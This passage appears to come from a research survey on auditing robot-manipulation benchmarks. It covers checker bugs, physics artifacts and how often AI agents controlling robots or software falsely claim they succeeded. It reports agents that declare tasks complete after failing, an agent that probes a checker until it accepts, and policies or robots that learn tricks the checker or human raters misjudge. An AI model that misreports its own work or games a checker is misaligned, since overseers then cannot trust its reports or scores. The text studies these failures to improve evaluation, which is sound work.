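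To find the cause, Chen and colleagues plotted each object's path together with the region the checker accepts, and watched video only when the plot looked suspicious. Recording every rollout would have increased the average time from 86 to 160 seconds. They found 22 bugs (places where the code doesn't match the intended task or test procedure) in seven benchmarks. They also identified four design limitations: checkers that ignore how the robot reached the result, fixed distance thresholds, unrealistic object masses, and motion smoothing that differs from that of physical robots.

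| RoboTwin task | Change to the test | Original policy | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe on a mat | The toe may point either way | 65% → 74% | 68% → 69% |
| Put bottles in a dustbin | The gripper must be above the bin just before each bottle enters | 24% → 24% | 28% → 22% |
| Place a fan | The fan weighs 600 g instead of 10 g | 40% → 38% | 61% → 33% |
| Scan an object | The tolerance is 50 mm instead of 25 mm | 31% → 58% | 36% → 50% |

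In each row, the original policy goes from behind to ahead. But with 100 rollouts per policy, each rate near 65% would have a standard error of about five points, so the smaller leads are weak evidence that one policy is better. Accelerated versions of one model also tend to have similar scores, which is probably why corrections reverse their order more easily than the order of the more varied policies in Song and colleagues' tests.

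Each change also needs its own justification. The shoe test clearly had a silent failure, since the instruction didn't say which way the toe should point. The dustbin test is harder to judge. In one rollout, the robot knocked a bottle off the table and it rolled into the bin, although the instruction was to pick it up and drop it there. Someone who only wants a tidy table might accept this. The added rule checks for the gripper above the bin during the last 250 milliseconds before the bottle enters, so it could reject a good throw from further away. For scanning, neither tolerance is obviously correct, so an evaluator should report scores over a range of tolerances.

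Changing the fan's mass changes the task, because a grip near the edge could hold the 10 g fan but let the heavier one slip. Further training with the corrected mass raised the original policy's score from 38% to 53%, which suggests that it scored low partly because it had learned with the wrong mass.

Only nine of the 22 bugs are mismatches between instructions, demonstrations and checkers. Another six occur when the benchmark sets up the task. In LIBERO-PRO, the task loader took the instruction from an outdated filename, so a policy could receive "turn on the stove" while the checker required the stove to be off. On one group of tasks, correcting such instructions raised the original policy's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first. The new order means little, because the three accelerated versions also rose, to between 52.2% and 52.8%. The bug had hidden nearly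 everything the four policies could do. In a RoboCasa task, the starting and target counters could be the same object, so the task counted as successful before the robot moved. Removing those scenes lowered π0.5's success rate from 20% to 0%.

The remaining seven bugs prevent an evaluator from repeating a test under the same conditions. For instance, a restored RoboCasa scene could have the robot and objects in their saved positions while the checker used targets from another scene, so it scored a saved success as a failure. An evaluator who replays saved scenes therefore has to save the checker's targets too. In another case, LIBERO didn't specify a version of MuJoCo, its physics engine, and different versions rendered different camera images. π0.5's success rate at picking up a bowl was 62% with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2.

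### Failures that come from the criteria

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, direct access to a simulated robot's control software but not to the success checker. They then classified 413 failed rollouts from three benchmarks. In 79, the checker required something the instruction hadn't stated, and in 19 it contradicted the instruction. Together, these 98 rollouts make up 24% of the failures.

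The share varied widely by benchmark, with 59 of 104 failures on LIBERO-PRO and 38 of 302 on RoboCasa365. Counting all 59 as successes would raise the agent's LIBERO-PRO score from 87.0% to 94.4%. That would be too high, because Chu and colleagues examined only failed rollouts. An audit limited to failures can find silent failures but not phantom successes, so correcting the score with its results can only raise it.

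Some of the 98 are also debatable. In 14 rollouts, the agent pulled a drawer out 62 to 136 mm, but the checker required more than 140 mm. Most people would probably call a drawer open at 136 mm, but at 62 mm it depends on what has to fit inside. In such cases, the agent may have interpreted the instruction reasonably when it claimed success, even though the verdict is failure.

*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar review, in which the researchers attributed fewer than half of the failed trials to the agent. The other causes were unstated numerical criteria, ambiguous instructions and defects in the interface between agent and benchmark, such as a limit the researchers had set on the robot's reach. They list these causes separately and leave the success rates unchanged, because classifying the first two requires a judgment about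 what an instruction means. This seems wise, since readers can then correct the rates themselves. In one trial where the agent was at fault, it reported success at putting bread in a toaster although the bread hadn't gone down.

### When the simulator decides the outcome

In a rollout of LingBot-VA, Zhou and colleagues found that after the robot placed a can in a basket and let go, the can shot out at 22 m/s although nothing had hit it. They call such an event a *contact artifact*. The checker correctly returned failure because the can wasn't in the basket. That verdict is a poor measure of the robot's skill, though it isn't a silent failure.

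Their auditing program, SimuGuard, records every physics step, because the launch happens between two camera images. It looks for an object that suddenly starts moving at a point of contact, then excludes motion that gravity or a push from the robot could explain. An object that falls a height Δz reaches a speed of

v = √(2gΔz), where g = 9.81 m/s².

An object that falls 5 cm reaches about 1 m/s. SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times its fall speed, and a can moving at 22 m/s easily exceeds that.

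The cause lay in PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. To measure the distance between two objects, PhysX works with triangles and treats very small ones as unusable. For a triangle with sides **ab** and **ac** in metres, the limit was

|**ab** × **ac**|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

which corresponds to an area of about 1.7 cm². A container's thin wall can produce triangles smaller than this, and PhysX may then report that the can is deep inside the wall when the two don't touch. In the can task, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. PhysX removes an overlap within one step of 4 milliseconds, and 0.0215 / 0.004 gives a speed of about 5.4 m/s. A newer version of PhysX has a much smaller limit. With that limit, PhysX no longer reported any of the 20 false contacts that the researchers tested, and it left four real ones unchanged.

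### Putting bounds on the score

Zhou and colleagues also show how to report a score when some rollouts contain artifacts. Let N be the number of rollouts and S the number of successes. Let A be the number of rollouts with an artifact, of which S_A succeeded. If only those rollouts could have ended differently, the success rate without artifacts lies between

(S − S_A) / N and (S − S_A + A) / N.

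The lower bound counts every affected rollout as a failure, and the upper bound counts every one as a success. On five tasks that involve containers, LingBot-VA had 216 successes in 260 rollouts, a rate of 83.1%. Artifacts occurred in 40 of its failures and 19 of its successes, since an ejected can may land back in the basket. Therefore

lower bound = (216 − 19) / 260 = 75.8%,

upper bound = (216 − 19 + 59) / 260 = 98.5%.

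To get a single estimate, the researchers replayed each affected rollout with the same recorded robot commands. Around the time of the artifact, they limited the speed at which PhysX could push the object out of an overlap to 1 m/s. The replay matched the recording exactly up to that point, so any later difference came from the limit. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes, and of the 19 successes, 10 became failures:

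replay estimate = (216 + 21 − 10) / 260 = 87.3%.

As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 rollouts without artifacts, and no outcome changed.

In the replay, the robot repeats its old commands even when the scene has changed. If it originally reached for a can that had flown out of the basket, it makes the same movement in the replay, where the can is still inside. New rollouts in a repaired engine avoid this problem. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 of these rollouts, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine, so the replay estimate was probably too low.

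The bounds also show when a ranking isn't justified. A second policy, HyVLA, scored 90.0% on the five tasks, seven points above LingBot-VA. But its interval, 86.0% to 96.0%, lies entirely inside LingBot-VA's, so the recorded rollouts can't establish which policy is better. In the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded in 290 of 300 rollouts (96.7%), too close to LingBot-VA's 98% to rank the two.

Such artifacts are concentrated in a few places. On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 719 times out of 780 in the repaired engine and 721 times in the original. SimuGuard flagged only 2 of 400 rollouts on LIBERO and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa, both of which use MuJoCo. People also need to check SimuGuard's flags. Engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags in RoboTwin's can task, but on RoboDojo and another benchmark, RoboLab, fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real.

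### A checklist for auditing a checker

1. Print the instruction that the policy actually receives and inspect the scene after reset. Make sure the named objects are present and the checker doesn't already return success. Record the versions of the benchmark and physics engine.
2. Run the scripted expert, if there is one, and look at the scenes in which it fails. Log every physics step and search for objects that jump, start inside a surface or stick to an open gripper. Repair these faults first, because a change in the physics requires new rollouts.
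3. Write down what the instruction requires before reading the checker. Then list every condition in the code and its helper functions. Mark each requirement that has no condition and each condition that has no requirement.
4. Stage a scene for every mismatch, using robot motions where possible. Include half-finished tasks, results that last only a moment, and valid alternatives such as using the other hand or choosing another free spot.
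5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the code to judge images of each scene from several sides. Discard scenes that a robot couldn't reach, and keep a separate list of those on which reasonable people disagree.
6. Correct the measured quantities, then the conditions, then the timing. If the instruction is at fault, rewrite the instruction instead of the checker.
7. Test the repaired checker on the expert's rollouts, on every staged scene, and on a few valid alternatives that played no part in the repair.
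8. Score the same saved rollouts with the old and new checkers. Count lost and gained successes separately for each task and policy, and repeat the scoring with several tolerances where the right one is uncertain.
9. Have people judge a random sample of accepted rollouts and a random sample of rejected ones. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to stage.
10. Publish the checker, the staged scenes and the number of disputed verdicts with the success rate. If artifacts affected any rollouts, publish the bounds as well. Rerun the staged scenes whenever someone changes the checker, a helper function or the physics engine.

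## Recording agents' claims and counting the false ones

Once a checker has passed its tests, an evaluator can use it to measure how often an agent's claims about its own work are correct. The evaluator needs to record the agent's claim and the checker's verdict for every rollout, without letting either influence the other. Few robot benchmarks record both. In a table of seven related works, Bai and colleagues list five that don't compare claims with physical outcomes and two that do so only in part. One of those two evaluates frontier models on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

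### Keeping the claim and the verdict apart

The agent ends the rollout with a function call that contains its claim, and the simulator then accepts no more commands from it. The checker reads the state, and a log stores the verdict next to the claim. Lyu et al. and Bai et al. both follow this order and withhold the verdict from the agent. If the task requires a hold, the hold can run after the claim, with the arm kept still.

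The agent needs a way to report failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examines four designs of software agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents write a status of "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Two designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their status contained no information about the result, and the study excludes them from its count. A robot agent's claims would be equally uninformative if it could end a rollout only by declaring the task complete.

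The log should also contain the last images the agent received before its claim and the time it last chose to look, so that an evaluator can later check whether the failure was visible. The evaluator also has to prevent the agent from accessing the verdict. General-purpose coding agents can open files and use a network, so Bai and colleagues audit each session for file and network operations and for access to the benchmark's internals.

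### Endings that reveal the verdict

Suppose a benchmark stops the rollout as soon as the cup is on the shelf and only then asks the agent for its claim. If the agent knows it had time left, it can infer that it succeeded, so its claim will be correct even if it never looked at the cup.

*Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* uses a neutral message to limit this leak. Its benchmark ends a rollout automatically on success, on certain early failures, or when the budget runs out. In each case the agent receives the same notice, "episode_ended", with no score or reason. The agent has no tool for checking the task, but it may still look at the scene before it closes the episode.

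How much the notice reveals depends on the mix of endings. In the tube-insertion task, an agent that had seen demonstrations without touch images succeeded in 15 of 100 rollouts. At least 48 of the others ended early because of a failure. Therefore

P(success | early end) ≤ 15 / (15 + 48) = 24%.

An agent that knew these odds would treat an unexplained ending as evidence of failure. On a task without early-failure rules, the same notice would suggest success. An evaluator who wants a claim that doesn't rely on this clue should ask for it before the rollout ends or turn off automatic endings.

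Some designs reveal more to the agent, as LLM4Robot-Bench does when it rejects a request to stop. If an agent's tools return the checker's success flag, the agent doesn't have to judge success itself. Its claims will match the verdicts, and a count of false claims will measure only whether it copied the flag. Such feedback may help the agent complete more tasks, but the evaluator can't use the same rollouts to measure how well the agent judges its own success.

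### Rates and their denominators

A rollout can end with a claim of success, a claim of failure or no claim, and the verdict can be success or failure, so there are six combinations to count. The counts below come from CodeActionBench, where Lyu and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for 75 attempts in their own reference *harness*. A harness is the program that passes images and tool results to a language model and carries out the calls it makes.

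| | Verdict: success | Verdict: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 36 | 13 |
| Agent claims failure | 0 | 14 |
| No claim | 1 | 11 |

Papers summarise such counts in different ways, and the results can look contradictory if the reader overlooks the denominator:

false-claim rate = false success claims / failed attempts = 13 / 38 = 34.2%,

false share of success claims = false success claims / success claims = 13 / 49 = 26.5%,

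claimed minus verified success = (49 − 37) / 75 = 16.0 points.

The false-claim rate measures how often the agent reports success after failing, so it is the natural figure for comparing agents. Someone who has just been told "done" doesn't yet know whether the attempt failed, so they need the share of success claims that are false. The last figure is how much a success rate based on the agent's own reports would exceed the verified rate.

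That difference can hide errors, because unclaimed successes cancel false claims. Here the agent made 13 false claims and left one success unclaimed, which gives (13 − 1) / 75 = 16.0 percentage points. With 13 false claims and 13 unclaimed successes, the difference would be zero.

Bayes' rule links the first two rates. Let p be the verified success rate, F the false-claim rate and T the share of successes that the agent claims. Then

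false share of success claims = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Tp].

For Opus 5 in the reference harness this gives (0.342 × 0.507) / (0.342 × 0.507 + 0.973 × 0.493) = 0.265, as before.

The formula also shows why a success claim deserves less trust on harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, had F = 15% and T = 98.2% in the same benchmark. At its success rate of 73.3%, only 5.3% of its success claims were false. If its success rate fell to 20% and F and T stayed the same, 38% of its success claims would be false. F and T might also change, since failures on harder tasks may be easier or harder to notice.

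### What the counts show in CodeActionBench

Lyu and colleagues gave each of nine configurations (a model together with its harness) three attempts at each of 25 tasks, for a total of 675 attempts. They publish full counts of claims by outcome for the three most successful configurations. The percentages of claimed success, the intervals and the last two rows below are calculated from those counts.

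| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | 57 of 75 (76.0%) | 49 of 75 (65.3%) | 41 of 75 (54.7%) |
| Verified success | 55 of 75 (73.3%) | 37 of 75 (49.3%) | 34 of 75 (45.3%) |
| False-claim rate | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 5% to 36% | 21% to 50% | 16% to 42% |
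| False share of success claims | 3 of 57 (5.3%) | 13 of 49 (26.5%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| False-claim rate, attempts with a claim only | 3 of 17 (17.6%) | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| False-claim rate if every missing claim had been "success" | 6 of 20 (30.0%) | 24 of 38 (63.2%) | 29 of 41 (70.7%) |

Astra's claimed success rate was within three percentage points of its verified rate. Opus 5 in the reference harness claimed success in almost two thirds of its attempts but succeeded in half. Judged by the agents' reports alone, Astra led Opus 5 by about 11 points, but its verified lead was 24 points.

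The sample of failures is small, especially for Astra, which failed only 20 times. Its false-claim rate is 19 percentage points below that of Opus 5 in the reference harness, but a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 41 points. The counts suggest but do not establish that Astra detects its failures more often. Better agents leave even fewer failures to study. An evaluator would need roughly 200 failures to estimate a false-claim rate of about 15% to within five points either way, which would take about 735 attempts at Astra's success rate.

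These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the attempts as independent. Each task has one fixed starting scene, and the agent tries it three times. If a tilted microphone looks upright in the camera image, it may mislead the agent in all three attempts. Astra solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, so the three unsolved tasks account for nine of its 20 failures. A task it solved at least once can contribute at most two failures, so the other 11 come from 6 to 11 tasks. In total, the 20 failures come from only 9 to 14 scenes.

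Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with a design effect. For groups of m attempts whose results have a correlation of ρ,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With two failures per task and ρ = 0.5, Astra's 20 failures would carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. An evaluator who has the raw data can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts. A benchmark can also vary the starting scene between repeated attempts, which gives more information for the same computation.

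### Missing claims

Of the 491 failed attempts across all nine configurations, 345 (70.3%) ended without a claim. The published totals imply that agents falsely claimed success in 74 of the other 146 and admitted failure in 72. When agents reported on a failed attempt, they were wrong about half the time. The false-claim rate over all 491 failures is lower, at 15.1%, because the denominator includes the attempts that ended without a claim.

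Claude Sonnet 5 made one false claim in 75 attempts, fewer than any other configuration, but that count is misleading because the model made an explicit claim in only five attempts. A limit on tool calls or simulated time cut off nearly all of the other 70, so what it would have reported in them is unknown.

The limits affect agents unequally. Lyu and colleagues allow 14 tool calls for each minute they estimate an expert would need. Their own solution for lifting a pot uses all 42 permitted calls. But a program counts as one call however many operations it contains, so an agent that writes longer programs can do more within the limit. The four configurations that relied most on programs reached the call limit in 6.3% of their attempts, compared with 56.5% for the other five. An agent may therefore have a low false-claim rate only because it makes one call at a time and runs out of calls before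 it can claim success.

Dropping the attempts without a claim is also risky, because agents that run out of time may be the ones that were struggling and knew it. It is safest to report the missing claims separately and give the range of rates they allow, as the table does. For Opus 5 in Claude Code, that range is wide, from 26.8% to 70.7%. When attempts without a claim are excluded, its rate is 47.8% in Claude Code and 48.1% in the reference harness. The two harnesses may differ mainly in how often the agent gets to make a claim, although 23 and 27 attempts are too few to be sure.

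Researchers can avoid most missing claims by reserving one call to the agent for the end of the run. When the budget runs out, the harness could stop the robot and ask the agent whether the task is complete. Researchers should mark these claims in the log, because the agent didn't choose to stop and it learns from the request that it ran out of time.

### Why the errors run in one direction

In all 675 attempts, agents falsely claimed success 74 times and falsely claimed failure twice. Because agents can choose when to stop, there would be an imbalance even if they made both kinds of mistake equally often, so it need not reflect a wish to look good. An agent that wrongly believes the cup is on the shelf stops, which makes the error final, whereas one that wrongly believes the cup isn't there carries on and may correct the error when it sees the next image.

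A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent looks at an unfinished task k times and mistakes it for a finished one with probability ε each time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it stops wrongly is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 5% and ten looks, the chance of at least one false claim is 40%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because the same ambiguous scene can fool the agent repeatedly, and in that case extra looks add less risk. Even so, an agent can have a high false-claim rate without a strong bias in any single judgment. An evaluator could test for such a bias by fixing the moment of judgment, for example by showing the agent equal numbers of finished and unfinished scenes and asking about each one once.

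Some of the 74 claims may also reflect different interpretations of the instruction, as with the partly opened drawers in the OpenRUA audit. When the task is to open a microwave door "wide", the checkpoint that Lyu and colleagues derived from the checker requires the hinge to reach 60% of its upper limit, so a claim of success at 55% would count as false. Lyu and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting some instructions and removing unstated RoboTwin requirements, such as which arm must open a laptop.

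In six of the 491 failures, the attempt met every listed subgoal and missed only a condition on the gripper, so at most six of the 74 false claims can be of that kind. Near misses on distances and angles may be more common. If benchmark results included how far the scene was from passing for each false claim, readers could count these near misses and distinguish a door open to 55% from one that never moved.

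### Failures that the agent had already seen

RUIBench tests two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The agents control the robot through 13 interfaces. These differ in the commands they accept, which range from joint angles to whole skills, and in whether the agent makes one call at a time or writes programs. The agent calls one function to end the episode as complete and another to give up. Bai and colleagues analysed the claims from one starting scene for each of the 30 tasks.

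| | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that end in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| False-claim rate | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False share of completion claims | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims that a fresh judge caught (23 tasks) | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look (23 tasks) | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The verified success rate can be calculated from the first three rows. For Claude Code, false claims make up 0.946 × 0.260 = 24.6% of all episodes. They are also 82.1% of the failures, so the agent failed in 0.246 / 0.821 = 30.0% of all episodes and succeeded in 70.0%. Its true claims also make up 94.6 − 24.6 = 70.0% of episodes, so it claimed practically every success. The same steps give Codex a success rate of 71.8%, again with practically every success claimed. Claimed success therefore exceeds verified success by about 25 percentage points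 for Claude Code and 20 for Codex.

Both agents said "complete" at the end of nearly every episode, so their claims are weak evidence of success. Codex failed in 28% of all episodes and in 22% of the episodes it called complete.

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the agents could have known that their false claims were false. They gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the instruction, the task's hint and the last image from each camera before the agent declared completion. The model had to decide from the images alone whether the task had succeeded. It caught most of the false claims and accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's, so it wasn't simply rejecting every claim.

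The result applies only to tasks whose outcome shows in a still image. Bai and colleagues removed six tasks because the judge rejected many true completions. One was playing a tune on a xylophone, which leaves no trace in the final frame. They also removed T-shirt folding, at which neither agent succeeded. Some failures in the remaining 23 tasks may still not show in the final frame, because the scorer fails an episode if the agent breaks a rule along the way, such as making an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi, or if a physics audit flags a problem.

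The percentages in the last two rows match 47 false claims for each agent, of which the judge caught 33 for Claude Code and 38 for Codex. On these counts, Claude Code had not looked again before making 23 of its 33 caught claims, and Codex had not before making 35 of its 38. This suggests that the last row covers only the false claims that the judge caught.

Even "without another look", the agent normally had a picture of the scene after its last movement, because RUIBench returns new images from all cameras after every reply that moves an arm. A rule that forces the agent to take one more picture might therefore achieve less than the 92.1% suggests. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model looking at images that Codex had already received, and it could recognise the failure when that was its only task.

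In two published examples, Codex reported a problem but still declared the task complete. In one, it had to set up dominoes so that a pendulum would topple them onto a bell. It reported that it had placed four dominoes in a chain and that one fell during handling. The judge cited the fallen domino as the reason for failure. In the other, Codex reported that a chess knight was lying on its side and that two pawns had moved.

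It is unclear why the agent and the judge disagree. The agent's memory of its work, which the judge lacked, may have misled it, since the earlier experiments on belief inertia suggest that expecting an action to succeed can outweigh a later observation. But their tasks also differed. The evaluator asked the judge directly whether the goal was met, while the agent had to choose between continuing, giving up and finishing. A simple control would be to ask the agent the judge's question just before it ends the episode, with its full history available. If it still missed the fallen domino, its history would be the more likely cause.

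### How a better interface can raise the false-claim rate

Bai and colleagues compared three ways for Claude Code to issue commands, with 90 episodes for each. Claude Code gave one action at a time, sent a fixed sequence, or wrote programs that could observe the scene between actions.

| Way of acting | Verified success | False-claim rate | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 57.8% | 71.1% | 27 |
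| Fixed sequence | 65.6% | 77.4% | 24 |
| Program | 75.6% | 86.4% | 19 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Programs have the highest false-claim rate but the fewest false claims, because they turned some failures into successes while the agent left a larger share of the remaining failures unreported. Programs may have prevented mainly the failures that the agent would have noticed or that would have used up its time. A completion claim was more likely to be true when the agent used programs, so the false-claim rate alone would give the wrong impression that programs made the agent less trustworthy.

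### Why checks on single actions barely helped

Since agents overlook failures, Bai and colleagues gave them postcondition checks. After each grasp or placement, a program tested whether the action had worked, using the robot's own readings and camera measurements but no simulator state. In one variant the program reported failed actions to the agent, and in another it also retried them automatically. Each variant ran for 60 episodes.

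| Variant | Verified success | False claims among failures |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.3% | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Failed actions reported | 73.3% | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 66.7% | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

The false-claim rate fell by 12.5 points in the last variant, but only because the agent failed more often. The number of false claims, again calculated from the percentages, rose from 14 to 15. With so few failures, none of these differences is reliable evidence that the checks helped or hurt.

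The checks were fairly accurate, agreeing with people's labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. The 20% error rate for placements is still a weakness, because the placement often decides whether the task succeeds. Automatic retries recovered a failed grasp in only 2 of 32 corrections.

Even perfect checks on each action would have missed some failures, because a task can fail even when every action passes. For example, a robot can place every domino successfully and still leave a gap too wide for the chain reaction to cross. Bai and colleagues call for a check on the goal of the whole task but don't test one.

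### False claims by software agents

Agents that don't control robots make the same error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analyses 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, in which eight families of language models handle requests such as changing a flight. A program compares the final state of the database with the required one, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. In 45% to 48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent told the customer that the job was done.

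The study sorts the claims in these conversations by searching for phrases that report success, such as "has been processed", or failure, such as "I'm unable to". About a fifth of the failures matched both kinds of phrase or neither. The study keeps these in the denominator but doesn't count them as false claims, so the false-claim rate would be higher if some of them were really claims of success. People who read a sample of 200 cases that matched only one kind of phrase agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

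The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether the repair worked. The study presents the link between the customer's role and the low share as a hypothesis. Telecom is a single set of tasks with about 15 false claims, and it differs from the others in more than the customer's role. If the link holds, it might also apply to robotics, where a person in the room could play the same part.

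On AppWorld, 1,425 of 1,879 failures (75.8%) ended with the status "success". This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and it leaves out 3,120 trajectories in which the agent stopped without writing a status. If all of these belonged in the denominator, the share would be 28.5%. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure isn't a guide to current agents. As in CodeActionBench, how missing claims are counted can change the rate more than the choice of model does.

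### The same agent at 15% and at 71%

GPT-6 Astra in Codex falsely claimed success after 15.0% of all its failed attempts in CodeActionBench and 70.9% in RUIBench. If RUIBench's figure covers one episode for each task and interface, it corresponds to 78 of 110 failures, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 79%. The upper end of CodeActionBench's interval is 36%. Both intervals are too narrow because scenes are repeated, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

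Missing claims can't account for it either. Only three of Astra's 20 failures in CodeActionBench lacked a claim, and counting all three as false claims would raise the rate to 30%. The budgets could matter much more for Claude. Opus 5 in Claude Code made no claim in 18 of its 41 failures. Counting all 18 as false claims would raise its rate to 70.7%, not far below the 82.1% that Opus 5.5 reached in RUIBench, where agents had more room to finish.

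The way the agent makes its claim is a plausible cause. CodeActionBench has a true-or-false field, so an agent with a fallen domino could end normally and enter "false". In RUIBench, the agent has to choose between declaring completion and giving up, and neither describes a job that is mostly done. Codex's report of the fallen domino reads like a partial admission, but its function call counts as a claim of completion. RUIBench also lets a program call every function except the one for giving up, so an agent can write "complete" into a program before it has seen the result.

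The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in the information they give the agent. In 8 of Astra's 20 failures in CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues found no confirmation that the gripper had reached the place where it had to act. Such failures are probably easy to notice. RUIBench includes tasks with rules to obey and hidden objects to find, and in these the table can look finished even though the agent has failed. CodeActionBench also makes the agent work out positions by marking points in images, which may force it to study the scene more closely than it would with an interface that detects objects for it.

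Neither study tests any of these explanations, since each uses only one form of claim. A direct test would run Codex with Astra on RUIBench's tasks twice with the same scenes and budgets, once with the existing pair of functions and once with a single ending function that has a true-or-false field. If the false-claim rate were sharply lower in the second run, the form of the claim would be a large part of the cause. If it stayed near 70%, the next comparison should swap the tasks or the perception tools.

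## Guarding the check against policies and agents that are optimised on it

CodeActionBench and RUIBench use the verdict only to measure what the agent did. Developers also use verdicts to choose among attempts, train policies and decide which skills to keep. These uses favour whatever the checker accepts, including failures it accepts by mistake, so a rare error can become common.

### How selection enlarges a small error

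Here is an invented example. A checker accepts every real success and wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. An agent works on 100 tasks. On 50 of them each attempt succeeds half the time, and the other 50 are beyond its ability. It may try each task up to n times, and it keeps the first attempt that the checker accepts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt at an impossible task is

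1 − 0.98^n.

The expected results are:

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks reported as solved | Tasks really solved | Phantom successes | Phantom share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 10.1 | 17% |
| 50 | 81.8 | 49.0 | 32.8 | 40% |
| 100 | 93.4 | 49.0 | 44.4 | 47% |

Beyond ten attempts, almost every additional task marked "solved" is a false success. Real checker errors are less evenly spread across tasks. If a checker is wrong on only two tasks, extra attempts at the other 98 add no false successes. But an agent that sees each verdict and revises its program can find a checker error much sooner than random attempts would.

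Training has a similar effect. Suppose a policy makes a proper attempt in 99% of its rollouts, and half of those succeed. In the other 1%, it uses a trick that always fails the task but always passes the checker, such as stopping with the object held above its target. The checker again accepts about 2% of failures. If developers retrain the policy on its accepted rollouts, and each new version repeats the mix of behaviours it was trained on, the ratio of tricks to proper attempts doubles every round because tricks pass twice as often.

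| Rounds of training | Share of rollouts that use the trick | Success rate according to the checker | Real success rate | Failures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 38% | 39% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% | 95% |

The checker's code is the same in every row, but its error rate rises because the policy increasingly reaches the state that the checker misjudges. An error rate measured on the untrained policy is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on the trained one.

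Researchers met this problem before language models controlled robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's post about the work describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the human raters. The robot didn't need to know anything about the raters to learn this. They preferred clips that looked like grasping, and training made the robot produce more of them. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

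### What agents have done when the verdict guided them

FAEA is a system by Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) in which a general-purpose coding agent controls simulated robots. The researchers disqualified two of its solutions, which had read simulator state or searched exhaustively. A check of the final scene alone can't detect either behaviour, so an evaluator also has to inspect the programs and logs.

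Sometimes the agent uses the verdict to work out what the checker requires. In ASPIRE (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes robot programs, tests them in simulation, revises them and saves useful lessons in a shared library. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran this procedure with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. In one task, the agent had to push a box of cream cheese to the front of a stove, but it was unclear which side was the front. The agent tried the sides in turn until the checker accepted one. Its final program carried the box there instead of pushing it, and passed in 43 of 50 new scenes (86%). If pushing matters, these are phantom successes. Even if it doesn't, the score depends on information the agent got from the checker.

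Fan, He and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such side effects in *CaPtain*. They trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to control a simulated arm by writing short programs. The model first imitated examples from larger models, then trained with reinforcement learning on the LIBERO tasks. An episode has up to 60 requests, and in each one the model can run code that takes images, measures objects or moves the arm. The model calls a function named "finish" to declare the task complete. The simulator then scores the final state without telling the model the result.

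| How the episode ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| Success, and the model calls "finish" | 1 |
| Success, but the model never calls "finish" (a missed finish) | 0.25 |
| Failure without a call to "finish" | 0 |
| Failure because the budget ran out | −0.1 |
| Failure, but the model calls "finish" (a false finish) | −0.3 |

A false finish is a false success claim, and a missed finish is a success that the model didn't declare. In an earlier training run, missed finishes rose to about 20% a round. The model also packed more movement commands into each request as training went on. Successful episodes went from an average of 0.69 movement commands per request to 1.05, while failed episodes went from 0.78 to 1.39. The limit on requests didn't prevent this, because one request can contain any number of movements.

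Fan and colleagues responded with small penalties. Once the task is solved, the penalty is 0.008 for each further movement and 0.005 for each further request, up to a total of 0.45. If the goal conditions have held for 15 requests in a row, the episode stops and counts as a missed finish. There is also a penalty of 0.008 for each movement beyond 1.5 times the typical number for the task, and of 0.02 for each failed or rejected movement.

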